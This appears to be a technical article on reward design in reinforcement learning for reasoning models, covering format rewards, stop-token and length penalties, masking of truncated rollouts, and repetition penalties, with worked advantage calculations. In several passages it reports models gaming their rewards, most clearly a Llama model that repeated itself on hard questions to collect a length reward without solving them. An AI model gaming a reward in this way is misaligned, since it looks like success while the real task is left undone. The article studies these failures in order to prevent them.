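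The models noticed the problem. Fan and colleagues divided each chain of thought into paragraphs and had GPT-4o identify those where the model raised doubts about whether the question could be solved. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 95.5% of its responses, on average in the second paragraph of about 54. After that, it mostly looked for other readings of the question. The word "but" appeared 49 times in an average response, compared with 7 when the question was complete.

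This resembles the semantic loops on hard problems, and the account of easy and hard steps may explain it. No calculation can make progress on an unanswerable question, so the only useful step is to say that it can't be answered and stop. A model that has rarely seen a long chain of thought end that way will assign this step a low probability, while rereading the question remains easy. Nobody has measured those probabilities, so this explanation is an inference.

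Fan and colleagues suspect that the behaviour begins in reinforcement learning, which typically rewards correct answers and the right format but does too little to limit length, and that distillation then passes it to other models. They tested only the second part. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unsolvable formulas, it abstained less often and wrote longer answers to GSM8K problems. The increase in length was greatest for problems with a missing number, but answers to complete problems also grew, so the model may have learned to be wordy in general. Fine-tuning it on 50 responses to solvable problems for comparison would show how much the missing information mattered.

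A later study found a weaker effect on length. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, tested reasoning models from six families on a wider range of questions, including some with false premises or unknown answers. The chains of thought were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, but the probability that they were truly longer was only 85%. The gap may have been narrower because the prompt warned the models that information might be missing and told them to stop if it was, and because responses could not exceed 10,000 tokens.

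Comparisons with instruction-tuned versions of the same models again suggested that reasoning training was the cause. Only the reasoning versions tended to write more when they should have abstained. They were also worse at abstaining, while the instruction-tuned versions were better at abstaining than at answering. In an experiment with 83 people, response times also showed no clear difference between answerable and unanswerable questions.

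Tsvilodub and colleagues also found that the models needed at most about the first quarter of a chain of thought to identify the missing information. Based on this, they used reinforcement learning to reward the right outcome and penalize reasoning that continued after it was clear from the text whether anything was missing. Across several models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, abstention improved by an average of 14.7% and chains of thought became 44% shorter, while the models kept their ability to answer complete questions.

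## Rewards that teach a model to finish

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to finish even when the reward depends only on the final answer, because a truncated response usually contains no answer and so gets no more reward than a wrong answer. Many developers add a more direct signal, such as a reward for closing the reasoning section or a penalty for reaching the token limit. These signals still work when the model produces no correct answers, but they can also reward it for finishing with a wrong one.

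### What an answer-only reward already does

Suppose a fraction $f$ of rollouts finish and a fraction $c$ of the finished ones are correct. A correct answer earns 1 and everything else, including truncation, earns 0, so the mean reward is $fc$. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantages are

$$\text{finished: } c - fc = c(1-f), \qquad \text{truncated: } 0 - fc = -fc$$

The gap between the two averages is exactly $c$, so finished rollouts do better on average than truncated ones as long as some finished rollouts are correct. A finished rollout with a wrong answer still has a negative advantage, and training makes its stop token less probable along with the rest of its text. The model learns to finish because the correct rollouts outweigh the wrong ones. If its finished answers are always wrong, this reward does not teach it to finish.

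Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a reward of this kind, without instruction tuning it first. Each step used 128 mathematics problems with eight rollouts per problem. Correct answers received a reward of +1, and all other outputs received −1. Rewards of 1 and 0 would have the same effect, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference.

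| | First step | Step 460 |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts without a valid final answer | 40.8% | 2.7% |
| Correct rollouts | 7.1% | 50.3% |
| Median length in tokens | 521 | 3,917 |

The trained model wrote more than seven times as much as the base model and still nearly always reached an answer, so a model can evidently learn to finish while learning to reason at length.

Some of the early failures were probably responses that stopped but didn't follow the required format. The training prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", and a response without that line presumably counted as having no valid answer. The low median length also suggests that many early rollouts were short. On AIME problems, with a different prompt, the same base model's failure rate was only 12.2%. The fall to 2.7% therefore reflects learning the format as well as learning to stop.

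Finishing more often also explains little of the gain in accuracy. At the first step, 59.2% of rollouts had an answer, and about 12% of those answers were correct. At that same 12%, the higher completion rate would have raised overall accuracy from 7.1% to only about 11.7%. The rest of the rise to 50.3% must have come from answers being correct more often.

Correct answers are rare at the start of such a run. If accuracy were 7.1% on every problem, all eight rollouts would fail in 55% of groups, and the model would learn nothing from those groups. The share would be higher if some problems were harder than others. Even so, training accuracy reached 41.3% by step 50.

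A weaker model may never get that far. Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on easy, medium and hard sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems each. On the hard set, the model rarely earned a reward, and its responses grew much longer without becoming more accurate. The formula predicts this when $c$ is close to zero, because finished responses then have no advantage over runaway ones. On the easy set, the model's average score across six tests rose from 5.3% to 18.6%, although many of its responses were still truncated.

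The number of rollouts per problem mattered too. When Zeng and colleagues trained the larger Mistral-Small-24B with one or four rollouts per problem, response length rose sharply without a matching gain in accuracy. With 32 rollouts, length was much steadier, and accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher than with eight. They suggest that larger groups give more stable estimates of the advantage. A larger group is also more likely to contain a correct answer.

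A model that has learned to finish under random sampling may still loop under greedy decoding. In tests on Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Zeng and colleagues found that models trained at higher temperatures often became repetitive when decoded greedily, while models trained at lower temperatures did best when decoded at lower temperatures.

### Text after the answer

An answer-only reward may not discourage over-generation. Suppose a model writes the correct boxed answer at token 300 and then fills the remaining budget with new exercises. If the grader checks only the box, the reward is 1, and every token in the rollout gets the same positive advantage, including the thousands after the answer. If all eight rollouts for the prompt are correct, the advantages are all zero, so the reward does not favor responses that stop promptly over those that never stop.

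The reward therefore depends on how the grader handles several boxes. Many graders, including the one Zhang and colleagues used for testing, read the last box, so a model that goes on to a second exercise and boxes that answer too loses the reward for the first. But a model that repeats the same correct box, like the one in *ROSS*, still gets full credit, as does one that adds irrelevant prose.

Wu (2025) tracked this extra text during training by counting the tokens after the boxed answer, and compared GRPO with REINFORCE and RLOO. Wu trained Qwen2.5-3B directly from the base model for 93 steps on mathematics problems, with four responses per problem and a limit of 1,500 tokens. A correct boxed answer earned a reward of 1, and everything else earned 0.

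With all three algorithms, accuracy stopped improving before step 30, but the amount of text after the answer kept falling. Most of that text came from a small proportion of extremely long responses, which became rarer as training continued. Responses that contained program code, which tended to run on longer, also became rarer.

This reward doesn't directly favour short endings, so the improvement must have been indirect. The responses with code may also have been wrong more often, in which case training would have made them, and their long endings, less probable. Wu's measure covers only responses that contain a box and misses any loop that begins before the answer.

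Over-generation doesn't always fade on its own. In Wang and colleagues' Llama experiments, described earlier, even responses that counted as correct grew to the token limit. A developer who relies on an answer-only reward therefore needs to track the text after the answer separately from accuracy.

### Format rewards

A format reward gives credit for a required structure, whether or not the answer is right. The best-known example comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek prompted the model to put its reasoning between thinking tags and its answer between answer tags, and a simple program checked whether it did. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version without instruction tuning, using only rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. It avoided using a neural network as the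 judge because the model might learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

The closing thinking tag acts as a stop token for the chain of thought. A model that loops while reasoning never writes the tag, so it doesn't earn the format reward. But the tag doesn't end the whole response. A model can earn the reward and still keep writing after its answer, unless the format reward also checks the text that follows the answer.

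A format reward can also give partial credit. Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, trained two models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Their format score has four parts:

| What the response contains | Score |
|---|---|
| An opening thinking tag | 0.1 |
| A properly closed thinking block | 0.3 |
| A boxed answer | 0.1 |
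| A thinking block that ends before the boxed answer | 0.5 |

Half of the format score depends on the model finishing its thinking before it writes the boxed answer, so a model that writes a box in the middle of its reasoning gets much less. The format score has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1 for a correct answer. A rollout that opens its thinking block and loops until the length limit gets 0.01 for format, and a fully formatted one gets 0.1. The score does not require a stop token. Gurgurov and colleagues did not train a version without the format score, so its contribution is unknown.

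Xin and colleagues isolated the effect of format by training several models with GRPO on mathematics problems and comparing a reward for correct answers with a reward for format alone. The format reward was 1 if the response contained a box with valid mathematical content and 0 otherwise, so the empty boxes that Llama produced in the experiments of Wang and colleagues would have scored 0.

In the first 15 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as much with the format reward as with the correctness reward, and made over 85% of its total gain. After that, the model trained only on the format reward barely improved. Average response length fell during the first 30 steps under every reward tested.

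Repetition fell over the same early period. At the start, the model's responses to the test problems had a high longest-repeated-substring ratio, mainly because the model stacked one boxed answer after another. It stopped doing this within 15 steps, and the ratio stayed low. The same happened with the correctness reward, so an explicit format reward wasn't necessary to stop the stacking.

Xin and colleagues also tested a combined reward for format and length. Let $x$ be the response length as a fraction of the maximum and $p$ the preferred fraction, normally 0.5. The length part is

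$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2 & 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2 & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

The length reward rises from 0 for an empty response to 1 at half the maximum length, falls back to 0 at about 85%, and reaches −1 at the maximum. A response in the right format gets this amount plus 1, while one in the wrong format gets at most 0. The total is 2 for a well-formatted response at half the maximum length, 0 for a well-formatted one at the maximum, and −1 for one at the maximum without a valid box.

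The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics tests before and after training with each reward.

| Model | Before | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid (mid-trained Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
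| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

Two rewards that don't depend on the correctness of the answer worked nearly as well as one that does, at least for the Qwen models. These models could apparently already solve many of the problems but presented the results badly. The gap was larger for the Llama and Mistral models, where the format reward alone produced at most about half the gain of the correctness reward. More than half of the combined reward's lead on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model comes from two additional AIME problems out of 30, so the lead is less impressive than it looks.

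Preferred lengths between 0.4 and 0.8 of the maximum gave similar results, but extreme values failed. At 1.0, which removes the penalty for long responses, response length quickly approached the limit and truncation followed. At 0.1, responses kept getting shorter, and accuracy rose early but then fell.

Some loops remained even in the version with a penalty for long responses. In one problem about two dog walkers, the model had to find a nonzero number $x$. It set up the wrong equation, obtained $x = 0$, wrote that the problem ruled this out and that it would solve the equation again step by step, and then repeated the same lines. Xin and colleagues suspect that such repetition can be a way to collect the length reward.

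They also compared reinforcement learning with imitation as ways to teach the format. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

| Training | Valid format | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 61.7% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 88.7% | 51.3% |
| Imitating its own correctly formatted responses | 95.0% | 71.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, format reward | 96.3% | 70.1% |
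| Reinforcement learning, correctness reward | 95.0% | 74.0% |

The three methods that trained on the model's own fresh responses improved format about equally, while training on reference solutions barely helped and made the answers worse. Training on the model's own outputs seems to matter more here than the choice of algorithm.

### When a strict format reward backfires

Zeng and colleagues judged format rewards much less favourably. They compared their usual reward, which depended only on the answer, with a stricter one that gave −1 to any response without the required box. With the strict reward, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly became longer while its accuracy stayed flat, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start and did well at first, but its accuracy later dropped and its reasoning became much shorter.

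Their explanation is that a weak base model often finds a correct answer without boxing it. Suppose one rollout in a group solves the problem but leaves out the box, and another boxes a wrong answer. The strict reward gives the first −1 and the second 0, so training favours the wrong answer. A model that rarely gets the format right therefore learns mostly formatting and very little mathematics.

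Differences in the starting models and rewards help reconcile the two studies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already used a valid format in 87.3% of responses, so Xin and colleagues' reward had to correct only the remaining 12.7%. Their reward also gave 0 for bad format rather than −1, and their Llama model had gone through mid-training that included worked reasoning. Zeng and colleagues gave the strict reward to an ordinary Llama base model.

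The prompt can cause the same problem before any reward applies. Zeng and colleagues gave their weaker models a simple question-and-answer prompt, because a chat template that asked for a boxed answer often made them write a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training. They recommend keeping answers easy to check without enforcing a rigid format.

### A penalty for the missing stop token

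The most direct way to teach a model to stop is to penalise rollouts that contain no stop token. This method predates reasoning models. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch et al., 2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI project that trained models to summarise Reddit posts using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, a second network, the reward model, learns from people's preferences and scores each summary.

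The reward model scores a whole summary at its stop token, the only position where it was trained to produce a meaningful number. At other positions its output is almost always negative and has no clear interpretation, so a summary without a stop token has no valid score. The "EOS trick" gives such a summary a fixed score of −1, which also discourages summaries that run past the limit of 53 tokens. Huang and colleagues infer that OpenAI's original project did the same.

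A fixed score works as a penalty only if finished responses usually score higher. The researchers set the scale so that summaries written by people average 0, which puts the fixed score of −1 below that of a typical human summary. But individual scores vary widely. For one post, the reward model gave −3.4 to a summary from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning and −1.7 to the human summary. A response to that post with no stop token would have received −1, a higher score than either.

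Huang and colleagues did not train a version without the trick. Their final models always learned to end their summaries, but the researchers credit this to their earlier choice to use a padding token separate from the stop token. Training software adds padding tokens to short examples so that all examples in a batch have the same length, and it ignores the model's predictions for those tokens. Many developers use the stop token as padding, which makes the software also ignore the real stop token at the end of each example, so the model often never learns to stop.

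Once a model rarely finishes, a penalty for unfinished outputs can't easily repair it, because training can favour stopping only if the model sometimes stops. If each rollout has a 1% chance of finishing, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a finished rollout. In the other groups, every rollout gets −1, so every advantage is zero and the penalty has no effect.

When some rollouts do finish, the penalty can be very effective, but what it teaches depends on the rest of the group. Take a group of eight in which five rollouts finish with wrong answers and three are truncated. With an answer-only reward, all eight get 0, and the group provides no signal. If truncation earns −1 instead, the mean reward is −0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The advantages are then

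$$\frac{0-(-0.375)}{0.484} \approx +0.77 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{-1-(-0.375)}{0.484} \approx -1.29$$

for the finished and truncated rollouts respectively. The model learns to stop, but the update also makes every token of the five wrong solutions more probable.

The table extends the example to groups that contain correct answers, which earn 1.

| Correct / finished wrong / truncated | Penalty | Advantage if correct | If finished wrong | If truncated |
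|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 5 / 3 | none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0 / 5 / 3 | −1 | – | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 1 / 4 / 3 | none | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 1 / 4 / 3 | −1 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| 4 / 1 / 3 | none | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 4 / 1 / 3 | −1 | +0.94 | −0.13 | −1.21 |

A finished wrong answer gets a reward of 0, so its advantage is positive whenever the group's mean reward is negative. With a truncation penalty of −1, this happens when truncated rollouts outnumber correct ones. The penalty therefore reinforces wrong answers mostly on hard problems and early in training.

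Reducing the truncation penalty doesn't help in a group with no correct answers. If the penalty is 0.1 instead of 1, the mean and standard deviation both shrink by a factor of ten, so the advantages are still +0.77 and −1.29. In an algorithm that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the smaller penalty would produce smaller advantages. In groups with a correct answer, a smaller penalty helps because fewer correct rollouts are needed to make the mean positive.

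A format reward can act as a penalty for failing to stop. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues at Tencent, 2025) gives a wrong answer to a mathematics problem −1 and adds 0.5 for the correct tags. A wrong answer in the right format therefore gets −0.5, while a rollout that runs out of tokens before closing its thinking block gets −1. In a group with five rollouts of the first kind and three of the second, the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29 respectively.

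*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains only on groups with at least one correct and at least one incorrect rollout, according to the formal statement of its objective in *UloRL* (2025). Applied literally, this condition removes the group of five wrong answers and three truncations, whatever the penalty. It keeps the group with one correct answer, in which the penalty still makes the advantage of a wrong answer positive.

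### Penalties near the token limit

A missing-stop penalty treats a response that finishes one token before the limit completely differently from one that needs one token more. *DAPO* replaces this sudden jump with a gradual penalty. If $|y|$ is the response length, $L_{\max}$ the maximum and $L_{\text{cache}}$ the width of a buffer below it, the penalty is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} \\[1ex] \dfrac{(L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}})-|y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max}-L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[2ex] -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

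The training program adds a length penalty to the reward for correctness. With a maximum of 8,192 tokens and a buffer of 2,048, the penalty is 0 for responses of up to 6,144 tokens, −0.5 at 7,168 tokens, and −1 at the maximum. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a correct response of 7,168 tokens gets 0.5 in total, but one that finishes exactly at the maximum gets 0, the same as a short wrong answer.

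Unlike the missing-stop penalty, this one can give different scores to responses that all finish, so it can penalize long responses before any are cut off. But it measures only length. A response that starts looping at token 500 gets the same −1 as one that starts at token 7,000, because both run to the limit, and so does a sound solution that needed slightly more space. The version in the training library verl has an adjustable factor that sets the penalty's strength.

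The Tencent team trained models on general requests as well as mathematics, using a reward model to score the open-ended answers. The models learned to write longer and longer answers with little thinking. The team therefore adapted the formula to penalize the length of the answer minus the length of the thinking. The penalty begins when the answer is 512 tokens longer than the thinking and reaches −1 when the difference is 2,048 tokens.

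A second penalty applied only to the answer and started at 1,024 tokens. The team also raised the overall limit in stages from 2,048 to 24,576 tokens, following the approach of Wang and colleagues. They report that the length penalties made response length grow more steadily. The main advantage of this design is that it leaves room for long reasoning, unlike a penalty on total length.

### Leaving truncated rollouts out of training

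Another option is to mask truncated rollouts, so that the program still generates them but their tokens don't contribute to the update. *DAPO* calls this overlong filtering. The argument for this is that a truncated rollout may contain good reasoning, and a penalty would teach the model to avoid that reasoning merely because it was long. The *DAPO* documentation for SWIFT, another training library, likewise explains that the penalty doesn't distinguish poor quality from excessive length. In the DAPO experiments, masking made training more stable and improved accuracy on AIME problems.

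The weakness of masking is that it also excludes loops, so training puts no direct pressure on the model to avoid them. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs* (2026), the blogger kalomaze argues that leaving out rollouts for being too long or repetitive makes training unlike real use, where nobody removes bad responses before the user sees them.

Some indirect pressure to finish can remain when truncated rollouts are masked, depending on how the program computes the group average. Suppose a group has two correct rollouts, three finished wrong ones and three truncated ones, and everything except a correct answer earns 0. If the masked rollouts still count towards the mean, each correct rollout gets +1.73 and each finished wrong one gets −0.58. The five finished rollouts then have a total advantage of +1.73, so the update still favours finishing. If the program also leaves the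 masked rollouts out of the mean, the figures are +1.22 and −0.82, which add up to zero across the five rollouts, and the indirect pressure disappears. The looping text does not become less probable through a negative advantage in either case.

Whether to mask truncated responses therefore depends on why they reach the limit. Masking keeps a strong model from being penalized for long but sound derivations, but if a base model's truncated responses are mostly loops, masking removes the examples that would teach it to stop looping.

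The DAPO results also provide weaker evidence for masking than its popularity suggests. According to verl's *Recipe* for reproducing the system, most of the original experiments, including the best one, did not use masking, because it partly overlaps with the gradual length penalty. The recipe omits it for the same reason.

*VL Norm* (2025) compared masking, the gradual penalty, and neither on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. All three runs used a 3-billion-parameter model and the other parts of DAPO. Neither addition helped. Masking produced the longest responses, which the researchers attribute to the lack of any penalty for running over. The gradual penalty, with a buffer of 2,048 tokens, produced the shortest, and they conclude that this limited both exploration and accuracy. The comparison covers one puzzle and one small model, and the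 paper promotes a rival method, but the differences in length are in the direction one would expect from the two rewards.

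## Repetition penalties in the reward

A repetition penalty depends on repeated n-grams in the text, so it can penalize a loop more than a sound derivation that runs out of tokens, whereas a penalty for reaching the token limit treats the two alike. It also applies if the model eventually breaks out of the loop and stops.

### Marking tokens or scoring the whole response

A repetition penalty can apply to the repeated tokens or to the whole response. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Yeo, Tong et al., 2025) applies it to the tokens. The training program scans the rollout one position at a time and keeps a set of the n-grams that have already appeared. If the n-gram starting at the current position is in the set, every token in that n-gram gets a fixed negative reward $P$. A token that belongs to several repeated n-grams gets $P$ only once.

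Suppose $n$ is 3, each word is one token, and a model writes "the word is sorted" three times in a row. The 12 tokens contain 10 overlapping 3-grams. The first four are new: "the word is", "word is sorted", "is sorted the" and "sorted the word". The other six are repeats, and together they cover tokens 5 to 12. With $P = -0.05$, those eight tokens get a total penalty of −0.40, and the first copy of the sentence gets none.

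A response-level penalty is a single number. If a response contains $N$ n-grams, of which $U$ are different from one another, the usual form is

$$R_{\text{rep}} = -\lambda\left(1-\frac{U}{N}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The example has four different 3-grams out of ten, so the expression in brackets is $1 - 4/10 = 0.6$. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, uses a version of this with 3-grams of words and applies the penalty only when the repetition passes a threshold.

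The two designs diverge as a loop gets longer. If the model writes the same sentence 100 times, the response-level ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.99 and can barely go higher. The token-level total falls from −0.40 to −19.8 and keeps falling as the loop continues.

In GRPO, a response-level penalty changes the advantage of the whole rollout, so the useful reasoning before a loop becomes less probable along with the loop. A token-level penalty can target only the loop, but it requires an algorithm that accepts rewards for individual tokens, such as PPO. Yeo and colleagues report that penalizing the repeated tokens worked better than applying one penalty to the whole response, but they give no figures for the comparison.

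The choice of $n$ matters as much as the design. Short n-grams recur in any long piece of mathematics ("is equal to", "we get that"), so a penalty on 3-grams also falls on normal writing, and *HAPO* (2025) found that a strong 3-gram penalty lowered accuracy. Yeo and colleagues use $n = 40$. A model can then write a 20-token sentence twice without penalty, because the first repeated 40-gram is complete only at the end of the third copy.

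Long n-grams also have weaknesses. If a 300-token program appears once as a draft and again as the final version, the penalty applies to all 300 tokens of the second copy, for a total of −15. A loop can also avoid the penalty by changing slightly each time. If a 20-token cycle contains a rising counter, such as "Attempt 14" and then "Attempt 15", no 40-gram ever repeats. An n-gram penalty does not detect semantic loops, whatever the value of $n$.

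Some developers combine several tests. *Time-R1* (2025), which trains a model to reason about the dates of events, computes three penalties: one for more than five identical words in a row, one for recurring phrases, and one for low n-gram diversity across the whole response. It uses the largest of the three, which is at most 0.5, so a loop that fails every test is penalized only once. It then subtracts either this penalty or a separate one for excessive length, whichever is larger.

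*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) builds on an existing length penalty that lowers the reward of individual tokens in long responses. It multiplies that reduction by 1.1 where a sentence of at least eight words, numerals or operators exactly repeats an earlier one. Repetition adds no penalty where the length penalty does not apply.

### Charging more for loops that start early

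A loop that begins early in a response wastes more computation than one that begins late, and it leaves less room for useful reasoning. In *MiroMind-M1*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) therefore penalized earlier loops more heavily when training a family of open mathematical reasoning models. Their program detects a loop and subtracts the share of the response inside it from the reward. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, a loop that starts at token 2,000 and continues to the limit reduces the reward by 0.88, while one that starts at token 14,000 reduces it by 0.15.

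Length penalties such as the gradual one in *DAPO* give −1 both to a rollout that loops until it reaches the length limit and to one that is cut off in the middle of a sound derivation. A repetition penalty distinguishes between them. To see the effect on training, suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, one is correct, five finish with wrong answers, one runs out of room in the middle of a sound derivation, and one loops from token 2,000 onwards. Before the repetition penalty, the correct rollout earns 1 and the others earn 0.

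| Rollout | Advantage without the penalty | Advantage with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +2.09 |
| Finished with a wrong answer | −0.38 | −0.03 |
| Truncated, no loop | −0.38 | −0.03 |
| Truncated, looping from token 2,000 | −0.38 | −1.90 |

The penalty makes the looping text much less probable and barely changes the probability of the genuine but unfinished derivation. It also has the side effect of removing most of the training pressure against the wrong answers, because every reward is measured against the group.

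As in *DAPO*, Li, Xiao and colleagues train only on problems with at least one correct and one incorrect rollout. They remove the other problems before computing the penalty, so it never applies when all eight rollouts loop. Hard problems, on which most reasoning models loop more, are the most likely to be removed this way.

The paper also describes two ways of handling over-long rollouts. They generally receive a reward of zero, but in the first stage of training the 7-billion-parameter model, any sample without a complete answer within 16,000 tokens is described as discarded. If those samples really were discarded, the penalty would have applied only to loops that the model escaped, not to any that ran to the limit.

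Li, Xiao and colleagues tested the penalty by training the 7-billion-parameter model with and without it and comparing accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Training was more stable with the penalty. They had left out the term that normally keeps a model close to its starting point, because that term can hold back the growth of long reasoning. They suggest that the repetition penalty partly replaces it by preventing the model's outputs from collapsing into a narrow range. They report accuracy curves but no count of loops, so the comparison is better evidence that the penalty stabilizes training than that it reduces looping.

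The finished 32-billion-parameter model uses fewer tokens to reach an answer than Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview, which was trained from the same distilled model. The paper attributes this to the repetition penalty, a more accurate answer checker, and a length limit raised in stages, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

### How a length reward taught a model to repeat itself

Yeo and colleagues give the most detailed account of why a developer might need a repetition penalty. They distilled QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, into Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B by fine-tuning them on its long solutions. They then trained both models with PPO on 7,500 competition problems, with a limit of 14,336 tokens per response.

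At first, the only reward was 1 for a correct answer. Llama and Qwen both wrote longer and longer chains of thought until many no longer fitted within the length limit. Accuracy then declined, and at some points in training it fell nearly to zero. Llama's response length fluctuated more than Qwen's.

The share of responses over the limit levelled off below 100%. Yeo and colleagues infer that the limit acted as a length penalty, as it can under any reward that scores only the answer. In these runs, the penalty was too weak or came too late to prevent the drop in accuracy.

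Their first remedy was a reward that depends on length as well as correctness. Let $L$ be the length of the response and $L_{\max}$ the limit. The reward moves smoothly from $r_0$ for an extremely short response to $r_L$ for one that nearly fills the limit:

$$R(L) = r_L + \tfrac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

In most of the experiments, the reward for a correct answer fell from +2 to +1 as the response got longer, the reward for a wrong answer rose from −10 to 0, and any response that reached the length limit got −10. The idea is that a model should be brief when it is right and think longer when it is likely to be wrong.

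| Response length | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | +2.00 | −10.00 |
| 25% of the limit | +1.85 | −8.54 |
| 50% of the limit | +1.50 | −5.00 |
| 75% of the limit | +1.15 | −1.46 |
| Just under the limit | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| At the limit | −10.00 | −10.00 |

This stabilised both response length and accuracy in training, and the Llama model did better on separate tests than with the plain reward. With more training, however, it exploited the reward by repeating itself on hard questions, which made its chains of thought longer, without learning to solve the problems. It also explored less, and the word "alternatively", which typically introduces a new approach, became rarer.

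This is unsurprising given the rewards in the table. A model that can't solve a problem gains about 7 points by lengthening a wrong answer from a quarter of the limit to three quarters, while a correct answer can gain at most 1 point by being shorter. The extra length earns this reward even if it adds no reasoning, and repetition is the easiest way to add length because self-reinforcement already makes repeated text probable.

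The second remedy was the token-level repetition penalty with $n = 40$ and $P = -0.05$. Yeo and colleagues compared two Llama runs with the same length reward, one with the penalty and one without. With the penalty, the model wrote shorter chains of thought and scored better on the separate tests. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with both the length reward and the penalty raised its average over four tests from 47.3% after fine-tuning to 49.7%, whereas training with the plain reward had collapsed.

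A repetition penalty can't make up for a reward that is badly wrong in other respects. In one experiment, Yeo and colleagues kept the penalty but raised the reward for correct answers from 0 to 10 as they grew longer. Responses became much longer, and the model became less able to stop within the limit. The penalty doesn't discourage unnecessary text that isn't repetitive.

They also noticed that the right penalty strength depends on how well the model is doing. The length reward favours longer text when an answer is wrong, so a model that gets few answers right repeats more and needs a stronger penalty. A fixed penalty may therefore be too weak early in training or on harder problems, and stronger than necessary later. They suggested adjusting it during training but did not try this.

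### How far back the blame should reach

A token-level penalty raises a question that a single score doesn't: how much of the blame for a loop should fall on the text that came before it? Reinforcement learning controls this with a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $l$ tokens later counts for $\gamma^l$ of its value. Yeo and colleagues modified PPO so that the correctness reward and the repetition penalty could have different discount factors, $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_p$. The advantage of token $t$ becomes

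$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0}\left(\gamma_c^{\,l}\, r^{\text{correct}}_{t+l} + \gamma_p^{\,l}\, r^{\text{rep}}_{t+l}\right) - V_t$$

where $V_t$ is the second network's prediction of the total.

If each of the 10,000 tokens in a loop gets a penalty of −0.05, the penalties add up to −500 without discounting. That whole sum counts against every token before the loop, including those in the first sensible line of the solution. With a discount factor of $\gamma_p = 0.99$, the summed penalty at any token is at most $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$ in size.

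| Discount factor | Largest penalty at any token | Share that reaches a token 1,000 places before the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 50 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 5 | 0.004% |

The correctness reward, by contrast, arrives only at the end of the response and has to reach the early steps that made the answer possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, a step 1,000 tokens before the end gets almost no credit for a correct answer.

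The next table shows the Llama model's results as percentages of correct answers. TheoremQA consists of university-level questions in mathematics, science and finance, and MMLU-Pro-1k is a sample of 1,000 exam questions from many subjects.

| $\gamma_c$ (correctness) | $\gamma_p$ (repetition) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro-1k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
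| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

Discounting the correctness reward by a factor of 0.99 left the model worse on all four tests than it was before reinforcement learning. The model also switched approaches more often in its chains of thought and quickly dropped any that didn't lead straight to an answer, presumably because only the last few steps before a correct answer earned any credit.

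The case for discounting the repetition penalty is weaker than Yeo and colleagues suggest. A discount factor of 0.999 gave the best score on three of the four tests. But 0.99, which they used in most of their other experiments, did better than no discounting only on MATH-500 and slightly worse on average (29.9% compared with 30.2%). The table reports accuracy, not repetition, so 0.99 may still have been better at preventing loops.

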